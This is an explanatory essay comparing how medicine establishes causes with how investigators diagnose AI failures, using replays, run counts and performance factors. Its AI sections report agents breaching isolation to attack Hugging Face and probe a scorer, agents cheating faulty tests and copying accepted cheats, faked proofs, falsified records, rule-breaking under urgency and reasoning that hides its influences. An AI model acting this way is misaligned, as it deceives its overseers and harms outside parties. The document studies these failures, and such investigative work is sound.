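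| Source | What the model can draw on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written during the task | Its internal state as it works | It may leave out something that influenced the result |
| An answer later in the same conversation | The earlier text and the internal states it computes from that text | The question may prompt a plausible story |
| An answer from a fresh copy shown the transcript | Whatever text the investigators supply | It may be no better than an onlooker's guess |
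| A report from a model trained to admit misconduct | Usually the same as for an answer in the same conversation | It may have learned to admit only what graders can detect |

A model that failed usually has little information about the failure that a fresh copy would lack. A pilot remembers a flight independently of the cockpit recording, but a language model normally has no memory of a conversation apart from its text. Its internal states depend on the text so far and on its weights, so a fresh copy given exactly the same text in the same form, including any hidden reasoning, would compute practically the same states. The original has an advantage only if the copy gets something different, such as an edited transcript presented as another model's work. If the software has replaced part of the record with a summary, the original has lost access to that part too.

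### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by adding a known influence on its answer. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the remark. Anthropic researchers ran such tests in 2025. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), they and an earlier team found that models frequently used a hint without mentioning it.

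Models trained to reason at length are more likely to describe what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that when a cue had influenced DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Suppose these rates apply to hints the model used, and that it never mentions a hint it didn't use. If its reasoning omits a harmful hint, the odds that the hint influenced it fall by a factor of more than 18 (1/0.054 ≈ 18.5), but if its reasoning omits a helpful one, the odds hardly change. An investigator therefore can't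 rule out a suspect line in a prompt as a cause just because the model's reasoning omits it. A rate measured with one kind of cue also may not apply to another, judging by the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026).

Models' explanations can also be unfaithful when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. A model may, for example, answer yes to two contradictory questions and justify each answer with a different argument. Reasoning models still did this, though less often.

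*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions that reasoning should meet if it is really how the model gets from the prompt to the answer:

- Sufficiency. Knowing the reasoning makes the answer easier to predict.
- Completeness. The reasoning captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. An unmentioned hint that changes the answer violates this condition.
- Necessity. Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

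Investigators can edit written reasoning to test whether the model's behavior depends on that reasoning. When Anthropic added a thought about harm early in Mythos 5's reasoning, attacks became much rarer. This shows that the written reasoning affected the model's actions, but not that it included every influence on them.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down. Hint tests that use such questions may therefore understate how much investigators can learn from the reasoning behind a long and difficult attack.

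### Planted thoughts and confessions

Anthropic has also tested whether models know anything about their internal states that a reader could not learn from the text. Its researchers added a pattern of internal activity corresponding to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. In control trials, they added nothing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models could sometimes detect the injection and name the concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

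*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the model is told that half the trials are controls. An onlooker who saw only the question would correctly guess whether there was an injection about half the time, and would almost never guess the word. A model that reliably did better would meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-awareness.

Even a correct report can include invented details. Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", which the researchers suspect was an embellishment prompted by the question. Detecting one planted concept is also much easier than working out which of many influences led to an action.

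In 2025 work on confessions, summarised in *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI trained models to report honestly on their own conduct. The model gives its main answer and then writes a separate report on what it did. Training rewards the report's honesty separately from task performance, so admitting to a shortcut need not lower the model's reward. In OpenAI's tests, the trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. Another group found that training models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also made them admit hidden objectives.

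The same training could change how a model behaves as well as how it reports. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by confining honest reporting to a small set of extra weights, which are switched off while the model does its main task.

A model's confession is better evidence of what it did than of why it did it. Investigators can check the files to see whether a model altered a test to make its program pass, as its confession states. But that check doesn't show whether the model would have altered the test if its instructions hadn't included a deadline.

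### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

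METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had AI agents identify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave when they joined during the busiest hour. Most gave several:

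| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automatic scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% to find solutions or records. The investigators concluded that the attack was primarily an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers.

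The agents' written reasoning was especially useful for revealing a false belief. Many agents had exercises they could not solve in the permitted way. They had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove success, but they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check. Without the reasoning, it would be hard to understand why agents that already had the codes spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Their behavior is consistent with this belief, which supports what they wrote.

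The 97 agents are weaker evidence about motive than 97 independent witnesses would be, because they had been reading one another's messages. There was also no comparison group. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, so at most about 50 did not. If those agents were just as interested in the scorer, that interest can't explain why only the others joined.

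One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Replays could test both parts of this explanation by giving agents a solvable exercise or hiding the other agents' messages. But the investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary and are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. They did not have time to check the 100 classifications carefully. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, though the ones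 they found were small and obvious tests.

### Testing an explanation

Air crash investigators can compare a pilot's account with the cockpit recording, the flight data and the wreckage. This evidence may show that a warning sounded earlier than the pilot remembers, but it can't show why the pilot ignored it. Nisbett and Wilson could check the reasons people gave only by varying the suspected cause across a group.

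When a model fails, investigators can rerun the same case with and without the suspected cause. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files and, when asked why, cites an instruction to keep folders tidy. Investigators could run the task many times with that instruction and many times without it. If the agent deletes the files equally often either way, there is no sign that the instruction mattered, even if the agent's explanation sounded convincing.

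Even an unreliable explanation can save work by suggesting what to test first. If an agent's instructions have 40 harmless lines and investigators test each at the usual 5% threshold, they will wrongly blame two on average. If they test only the line the agent named, they have a 5% chance of wrongly blaming it.

Before any rerun, an explanation is evidence of a cause only if the witness would have been less likely to give it if that cause had played no part. Explanations that credit Maier's decoy fail this test, because everyone who saw the decoy credited it although it did not help. The ExploitGym agents' reasoning about the transcript check is better evidence, because they wrote it while they were working, without being asked by an investigator, and then acted accordingly. If a model explains itself only when asked, and a fresh copy would give the same explanation after reading the transcript,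 investigators should treat that explanation as a hypothesis.

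## Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism as well as statistics

Doctors blamed thalidomide, halothane and RotaShield for injuries before anyone knew the mechanism. Some philosophers of medicine argue that statistics cannot establish a cause without evidence that a mechanism exists. Many supporters of evidence-based medicine, which ranks evidence by the type of study it comes from, think that good enough statistics can establish a cause on their own.

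### What the thesis requires

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 what others now call the Russo-Williamson thesis. As Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, states it, anyone who wants to establish a causal claim in medicine normally needs to establish two things:

1. The supposed cause and effect are appropriately correlated.
2. Some mechanism explains cases of the effect in terms of the cause, and can account for the correlation.

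An appropriate correlation is one that remains after allowing for every plausible confounder. If A is the cause, B the effect and C the set of confounders, then

P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | not A, C)

To "establish" a causal claim, investigators must be confident that it is true and that further evidence will not overturn it. Williamson distinguishes this from taking a precaution, such as the CDC's decision to postpone rotavirus vaccinations in July 1999. The word "normally" allows for a few awkward cases. Failing to treat a patient can cause a death, for example, but no physical process connects a treatment that never happened to the death.

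The second condition concerns only whether a mechanism exists. Investigators do not have to know its details, just as a person can know that something is holding up the floor without knowing what it is. Broadbent (2011), a critic of the thesis, makes this comparison in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*. The thesis also does not require two kinds of study. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013) explain in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* that a single excellent trial could in principle provide evidence of both the correlation and the mechanism, though few trials are good enough.

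### Why a mechanism might be needed

Evidence about mechanisms helps investigators judge whether a correlation comes from chance, confounding or a flaw in the study. Williamson gives the example of a review of mobile phones and cancer by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). The largest study found a correlation between the highest levels of call time and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study confirmed it. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so IARC considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, though it did not rule out that phones cause cancer.

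The argument that a hidden factor could explain a correlation is less persuasive when the correlation is very strong. When Fisher made this argument about smoking and lung cancer, Cornfield's team answered him without any mechanism. They calculated how much more common the hidden factor would have to be among smokers than among nonsmokers to explain the difference in their lung cancer rates.

Evidence of mechanisms can also make up for a lack of trials. Some newborn babies cannot get enough oxygen because their lungs are immature, and a machine can oxygenate their blood outside the body. Observational studies suggested that the treatment raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood very well how the machine worked. Researchers still ran several randomised trials, in which babies in the control groups died. Williamson argues that these trials were unnecessary.

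A second argument is that knowing the mechanism helps researchers judge whether a finding applies to people or animals that nobody has studied. IARC had no studies comparing cancer rates in people with different exposures to benzo[a]pyrene. It still concluded that the chemical causes cancer in humans, because it causes cancer in animals and there was excellent evidence that the mechanism is similar in people. IARC did not draw that conclusion about d-limonene, which causes cancer in male rats, because the mechanism involves a protein found only in male rats.

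Such judgements can change. In 2000 IARC lowered its rating of the chemical DEHP because the liver tumours it caused in rats and mice seemed to arise in a way that was irrelevant to humans. It raised the rating again in 2011, after researchers found other pathways that might matter in people. Howick and Aronson warn that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete and may not apply outside the laboratory.

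Gillies's favourite example, in *Causality in Medicine and the Streptomycin Case*, is a randomised trial run by Austin Bradford Hill, in which tuberculosis patients who took streptomycin for six months improved far more than the control patients. Hill was cautious because the drug killed the bacteria slowly and some might become resistant. Some did, and many patients relapsed until doctors combined streptomycin with a second drug. Gillies concludes that relying on statistics alone would have misled doctors. But the trial's result was correct for the first six months. The mistake would have been to infer a permanent cure from it, and a longer trial could also have exposed that mistake.

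### Why positive trials of homeopathy do not persuade

Some homeopathic treatments have had only positive trials. Williamson says most scientists are right to remain unconvinced, because well-confirmed science rules out a mechanism by which the treatments could work. He makes the same argument about a deliberately absurd trial from 2001. The researcher randomly divided 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and in July 2000 had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays, even though their stays had ended years before the prayer.

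Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, replies that one can reject the prayer trial on statistical grounds. Death rates in the two groups were similar, the median stays differed by only a day, and it is unclear whether the researcher had chosen the two favourable outcomes in advance. This reply works for one flawed trial, but would be less convincing against a long series of good ones.

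A likelihood ratio explains the resistance better. Suppose someone gives retroactive prayer a one-in-a-million chance of working. If a trial has an 80% chance of a positive result when prayer works and a 5% chance when it doesn't, each positive trial multiplies the odds by 16. Five in a row multiply them by about a million, which makes the chance roughly even. But if there is also a 1% chance that fraud or a shared error produces positive results as often as a real effect would, the combined likelihood ratio can never exceed 100, as with the anaesthetist's relapses at work. The odds then stay below 1 in 10,000 however many trials succeed.

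Williamson objects that the starting probability is subjective. It is, but it is set so low largely because of what scientists know about mechanisms. Evidence against a mechanism therefore counts in this calculation too, without a separate rule that a causal claim needs a mechanism.

### Right without a mechanism, wrong with one

Howick points to treatments that doctors accepted on clinical evidence while their mechanisms were still poorly understood. People took aspirin for decades before anyone identified how it relieved pain, and researchers still do not fully understand how general anaesthesia works.

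The best-known case concerns childbed fever in nineteenth-century Vienna. About 10% of mothers died of it in one clinic and less than 4% in another, according to *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*. Ignaz Semmelweis blamed the dirty hands of medical students, who worked only in the first clinic, and found that fewer mothers died when the students disinfected their hands. Many doctors rejected his explanation because they saw no plausible mechanism. Semmelweis proposed one involving decaying matter in the blood, but it was wrong.

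Russo and Williamson used the Semmelweis case to support their thesis, since doctors did not accept his claim until germ theory supplied a mechanism. Broadbent, who calls finding the mechanism "a good goal, but a lousy method", asks whether they are describing what doctors did or recommending it. A description gives no reason to follow the doctors' example. If it is a recommendation, it would mean that without germ theory, doctors today could reasonably dismiss Semmelweis however many lives disinfection had saved.

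Plausible mechanisms have also led doctors into serious mistakes. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of them, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Its 1991 report gives these results after an average of ten months:

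| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The relative risk of death was 2.4, so by the formula (RR − 1)/RR the drugs caused at least 58% of the deaths among patients taking them. The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but they had not considered everything else the drugs might do to a damaged heart.

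Williamson replies that such cases support his thesis, because it requires a correlation as well as a mechanism. That reply is fair for these drugs, since nobody had shown that patients who took them lived longer. It is less satisfying for hormone replacement therapy, which had both a correlation and a proposed mechanism. One study compared 2,656 women who took hormones with 3,437 who did not, and found fewer deaths among the women who took them from all causes except cancer. The proposed mechanism was that oestrogen improved blood fats, widened blood vessels and reduced clotting. Doctors prescribed hormones widely until a randomised trial suggested that they made women more likely to die of heart disease, stroke and breast cancer.

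Howick concedes that assuming the randomised trial was right would be circular. But the earlier studies contained independent evidence of confounding, since women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones presumably don't prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. (Some researchers now think the therapy protects women in their fifties, who were a minority in the trial.) A defender of the thesis can say that doctors had never established an appropriate correlation. At the time, though, many probably thought they had both an appropriate correlation and a mechanism, and the mechanism made a confounded correlation easier to believe.

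This matters for evidential pluralism, the broader theory that Williamson and others have built on the thesis. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* that studies of mechanisms and studies of correlations tend to have different biases, so each can be used to check the other. That check failed in the hormone case. They also discuss critics' worry that weighing more kinds of evidence gives drug companies more room to present their products favourably. For instance, American regulators gave the drug aducanumab accelerated approval largely on evidence about its mechanism, and its manufacturer later abandoned it. Jones and colleagues recommend strict procedures like IARC's, in which separate groups of experts assess the human, animal and mechanistic evidence before the whole panel combines their judgements.

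### Whether strong statistics make the thesis trivial

One compromise is that investigators need at least one of statistical evidence and evidence of a mechanism to establish a cause, and need a mechanism only to explain it. Fiorentino and Dammann similarly hold in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation* that having both kinds of evidence is often sufficient but not necessary. Howick gives an example where a mechanism was enough. Radiotherapy shrinks large goitres, which are swellings of the thyroid that can press on the windpipe. Anyone who knows this can infer that radiotherapy will help patients breathe, and Howick questions whether the trial that confirmed it was ethical.

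But needing at least one kind of evidence does not mean that either kind is always enough. A plausible mechanism for the heart drugs misled doctors. Howick therefore accepts reasoning from a mechanism only if the chain from treatment to outcome has no obvious gaps and the reasoning allows for the body's complexity and for chance.

Williamson offers a different compromise, in which clinical studies alone can establish a cause because they can show that some mechanism exists. For this, there must be enough good, independent studies, most of them must agree, and the effect must be large. Investigators must also rule out other explanations, such as selective reporting, and have no other evidence against a mechanism. If causation is the only explanation left, there must be some mechanism, even if nobody has any idea what it is.

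Howick considers it circular to require evidence that a mechanism exists as well as statistics. If a trial shows that a drug works, and everything that works has a mechanism, then the trial also shows that there is a mechanism. Anyone who established a cause by statistics would automatically meet the mechanism requirement, so the requirement would never change the conclusion.

We can test this objection by looking for cases where the condition changes a verdict. The condition makes no difference when the studies are strong and nothing counts against a mechanism, but Williamson says such cases are very rare in IARC's evaluations. It can matter in other cases. In the prayer trial, evidence against a mechanism blocks a conclusion that the statistics seem to support. Evidence for a mechanism also allowed a conclusion that the statistics alone had not settled, about aristolochic acid, a substance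 in some Chinese herbs. IARC judged the human evidence limited in 2002. Several years later that evidence had hardly improved, but laboratory evidence of the mechanism had become strong, and IARC concluded that the acid causes cancer.

The thesis is therefore not trivial. However, the verdict on aristolochic acid changed because of detailed knowledge of how it acts, which is more than the thesis strictly requires.

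### The dispute over smoking

Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, argues that smoking is a plausible counterexample to the thesis. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered whether a common cause might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, and concluded that smoking was a cause "in the ordinary sense". It suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. Nobody had established a mechanism, but Wilde thinks these proposals would have been out of place unless it was already established that smoking caused lung cancer.

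A defender of the thesis could reply that the epidemiological studies themselves established that a mechanism existed. Wilde doubts this, because such studies reveal very little about a mechanism's details. That seems a weak reason, since the thesis does not require them. By 1962 the evidence that smoking caused cancer was also evidence, about equally strong, that some mechanism existed.

Gillies had responded to the smoking case by weakening the thesis. According to Wilde, Gillies holds that investigators must establish the correlation but need only a plausible mechanism, one that general background knowledge supports even if nobody has tested it. By 1976, for instance, scientists knew that smoke carried many chemicals into the lungs and that some chemicals could cause tumours. The weaker thesis fits smoking well, but it is open to Hill's objection that plausibility depends on the biology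 of the day. Semmelweis's critics could have used even this weaker thesis against him.

Wilde raises a further problem for Gillies's version of the thesis, which allows investigators to establish a cause without establishing that a mechanism exists. Supporters of the thesis generally think that a causal claim explains an illness by pointing to a mechanism that exists. If so, "smoking causes cancer" implies that there is a mechanism, and nobody can establish the claim without also establishing that the mechanism exists. Wilde proposes separating the evidence that investigators start with from what follows from their verdict. They can start with a merely plausible mechanism, but when they establish the cause, they also establish that a mechanism exists.

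This is consistent, but it means that only Gillies's version can guide research. The original thesis then describes what investigators have learned by the time they finish.

### Causes as dispositions

In *Causal Evidence and Dispositions in Medicine and Public Health*, Rocca and Anjum (2020) start from a theory of causation in which a drug causes an effect through a disposition, which is a property of the drug itself. They say this disposition produces the effect only in combination with other dispositions, such as the patient's. Thalidomide, for example, has a disposition to damage limbs, but it does so only in embryos at a vulnerable stage. These interacting dispositions resemble Rothman and Greenland's component causes.

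On this view, even a perfect trial gives only an indication of a cause. Removing the uterus prevents pregnancy, so a researcher who knew no biology might conclude from a trial that the uterus causes pregnancy, when it is only a necessary condition. Rocca and Anjum recommend using case studies and patients' own accounts to form a hypothesis, then testing it with trials, laboratory work and further observation. Patients who respond unexpectedly are especially useful because they may reveal a missing partner.

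Their approach is a good guide to what to study next, but it is a very demanding standard of proof. The distinction between a cause and a necessary condition also often makes no practical difference, because removing either one prevents the harm.

### Three drugs under each rule

The table applies each position to what researchers knew about the three drugs when they first made a serious case against them. The entries are judgements, and supporters of each position might dispute some of them.

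| What the rule requires | Thalidomide, 1962 | RotaShield, 2001 | Halothane, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism's details | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| A correlation and some mechanism (Russo and Williamson) | Met | Met | Doubtful |
| A correlation and a plausible mechanism (Gillies) | Doubtful | Met | Doubtful |
| Strong comparative studies (evidence-based medicine) | Probably met | Met | Not met |
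| At least one of the two kinds of evidence | Met | Met | Probably met |
| An understanding of dispositions and their partners (Rocca and Anjum) | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The rate of bowel obstruction soon after the first dose of RotaShield was so high that chance and confounding were very unlikely explanations. Some mechanism therefore had to exist, and a live virus multiplying in the gut was a plausible starting point. The evidence would have been enough for a verdict under all but the two most demanding rules, which it still does not satisfy.

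Thalidomide is a harder case for Gillies's version. Rocca and Anjum write that the cases contradicted earlier assumptions about which tissues the drug could affect, and led to new theories about the placenta as a barrier. A doctor who trusted the older biology might have found the mechanism implausible. But the statistical evidence was unusually strong for observational evidence. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 ranking, which Clarke and colleagues reprint, has five levels for evidence of harm. As an exception, it places observational studies with dramatic effects in the second level, while reasoning from mechanisms is in the lowest.

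Halothane divides the positions for another reason, which is that the correlation was the weak part of the evidence. The national study had found only an average rate of fatal liver necrosis with halothane, and the best evidence came from one anaesthetist's exposures to the drug. Clarke and colleagues count N-of-1 trials as statistical evidence, on the grounds that the number of exposures matters rather than the number of people. But he had only one controlled exposure, without a placebo, and stress remained a possible explanation. The antibodies that Neuberger's team found in 1981 made that explanation much less likely. This makes halothane the strongest of the three cases for looking at mechanisms, since the reaction was too rare to detect by comparing 856,500 anaesthetics.

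The choice of rule need not have delayed the withdrawal of any of these products, since even Williamson allows precautions before a cause is established. The choice matters more for predicting the effects of related products. Once researchers knew which compound made halothane dangerous, they had a reason to suspect isoflurane too. They had no comparable knowledge to apply to the rotavirus vaccines that followed RotaShield, so they had to measure each one's risk separately.

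## Which methods carry over to AI failures and what each can show

Like the rotavirus researchers, investigators of AI failures usually have to measure a risk without knowing the mechanism. They can do this better if they can find out what happens without the suspected cause.

The earlier cases differ mainly in how investigators got that comparison. Doll and Hill looked for non-smokers, Murphy's team compared the same infants at different times, the SAMSON trial switched each patient's tablets, and AISI edited the information available to Mythos 5. The conclusions are weakest where investigators had no good comparison, as with the tired crew at Guantánamo and Ms. A's psychosis.

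The background rate mattered almost as much. A few dozen babies with phocomelia were enough to implicate thalidomide because the condition was so rare. Muscle pain is common, so it took trials with 123,940 people to measure how much statins add to it.

### What a saved model makes possible

A saved model is easier to retest than a patient. A patient who has had halothane may react differently the next time, and a statin patient may need time for the last tablet to wear off. Running a saved model does not change its weights, so only text carries over from one run to the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's successful cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started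 without that example. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Investigators can also run thousands of copies at once. But they face four obstacles that doctors mostly do not.

Companies sometimes replace models before anyone can investigate a failure. OpenAI had deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so METR's team could not rerun it. A newer version is a poor substitute. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a failure rate holds only for a stated version, group of users and set of conditions.

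Even with the right model, investigators may be unable to recreate the original conditions. Web pages change, and strangers cannot repeat their replies, so AISI and Anthropic both used an AI system to simulate the results of Mythos 5's actions. Investigators can partly make up for this by varying the details they are unsure of. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistent behavior despite rewording and changes in the environment as part of reliability. If trivial changes greatly alter the failure rate, a single reconstruction is a poor guide to the original incident.

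A model may also recognise a replay as a test, much as a statin patient might identify a tablet by its taste. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, distinguish a model that notices that a setting is artificial from one that works out what is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve a funding email for a company whose files showed that its technology was helping to track an ethnic minority. The model behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a test. This suggests that suspecting a test had little effect on its behaviour in this scenario, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

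Finally, replays cannot test a cause that acted during training, such as the thumbs-up ratings suspected of making GPT-4o sycophantic. Even if OpenAI trained one model with the ratings and one without, it would have only one model in each group. If the same training recipe can produce noticeably different models by chance, thousands of conversations with these two would measure the difference between them precisely without showing that the ratings caused it.

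### How many runs a rare failure needs

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A thousand runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 333. In 84 runs of Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate had cheated and that the cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. That result is still consistent with a cheating rate of up to 3.6%.

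Telling two low rates apart takes many more runs. Suppose that removing a suspect line from a prompt cuts the failure rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. An investigator who wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold needs, with the line and again without it, about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.001996 + 0.000999)/0.001² ≈ 23,500

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The test needs 47,000 runs in all, to compare about 47 failures with about 24. If each run took ten minutes, 100 copies working in parallel would finish in just over three days.

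| Failure rate without the line | Failure rate with it | Runs needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,100 |

Investigators need fewer runs if they start with the kinds of request that often fail. Suppose that 1% of users' requests are of a risky kind that fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail. A thousand requests sampled at random from all users would produce about one failure. A thousand risky ones would produce about 100, and multiplying that 10% rate by the 1% share gives the overall rate of 0.1%. This works only if the investigator knows the share and is right that the other requests never fail.

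Without that reweighting, failures that testers deliberately provoke don't reliably indicate how often users will encounter them. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM programs in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 from fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

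### When agents copy one another

These calculations assume that runs are independent. That assumption fails when agents share files or messages, because one run can then affect another, which statisticians call interference. The same problem arises with infectious diseases, where vaccinating one person can protect a neighbour.

In Vaid's problems, one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that the record labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work.

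That contrast probably overstates the teammate's influence. A cheat appeared in the record because an agent had already cheated, perhaps on a problem that made cheating tempting, and its teammates may have had the same problem. Vaid also set the number of accepted cheats in the record. For the same model, cheating rose from 44% with no accepted cheats to 96% with one, a relative risk of 2.2 instead of 23. The 44% seems to come mostly from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, since lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. For an older model, GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%.

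Because of interference, one agent's success at cheating can lead others to cheat, and the resulting cluster can look like the effect of an outside cause acting on all of them. Tests of lone agents would predict about one cheat in a team of 16, but there could be 15 once a cheat has been accepted. By the calculation that made three cases of phocomelia so alarming, those 15 would be overwhelming evidence of an outside cause.

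It also shrinks the evidence. If the outcomes of two agents in the same team have a correlation of ρ, then n agents in teams of m are worth only

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 agents in teams of 100 are worth about 183. The same applies within a run. UK AISI counted 17 harmful actions by Mythos 5, but they came from nine runs, and an agent that has created one fake account is likely to create another.

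Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, and on one problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. If the agents were independent, the 95% upper bound on the cheating rate would be 0.1%. But Vaid counted each agent once per round, and the totals imply that these agents came from only four networks. If the network is the proper unit, the 95% upper bound on the chance that cheating appears in a network is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. The result is also weak evidence about other problems, since cheating reached 30% on the other problem.

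Copying between agents can also make an experiment fail. If investigators give a suspect instruction to half the agents in a team, the other half may copy the results. Both halves will then fail equally often, and the instruction will look harmless. Investigators should instead assign whole teams at random and count each team as one observation. Stopping the first agent that misbehaves may not keep others from doing the same. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

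Real incidents are harder to interpret because nobody assigned the exposure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack would probably not have found their message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. That inclination could explain both the exposure and the outcome, as with Fisher's hidden gene. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a clearer route, through a shared library. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically stored accepted proofs in the library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones, so the 34 problems that the agents then "solved" were not independent failures.

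### Performance-shaping factors for models

SPAR-H's multipliers for fatigue or poor procedures rest largely on expert judgement. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) and *NuHF Claw* (2026) add that fixed multipliers miss how conditions change during an event. Investigators can measure a condition's effect on an AI model directly.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation covered large purchases, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. The experiment varied the wording of the rule, the fine for breaking it, and the pressure from managers and staff, with 25 runs for each combination.

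The table suggests seven factors, with a test for each. The last three are inferences from the incidents, and their effects still need measuring.

| Factor | Test | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Add a plea of urgency | Llama 4 Maverick's compliance fell from 68% to 0% |
| Wording of the rule | State it as a command or as a fact | Gemini 3 Flash complied 100% and 40% of the time |
| Weak penalty | Mention a small, unlikely fine | Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% |
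| Accepted misconduct by others | Add one accepted cheat to the record | GPT-4.1's cheating rose from 9% to 86% |
| No permitted solution | Give matched solvable and unsolvable tasks | – |
| Inherited plan | Delete the plan but keep the facts | – |
| Lost context | Restart from the full record or from a summary | – |

When the rule was a plain statement with a small fine, every model complied 9% of the time or less under urgency, so Okamoto and colleagues call urgency a universal weakness. But Grok 4.1 Fast complied only 8% of the time with the same rule and no urgency, so for some models urgency could barely lower compliance. With 25 runs, a rate near 50% is also uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

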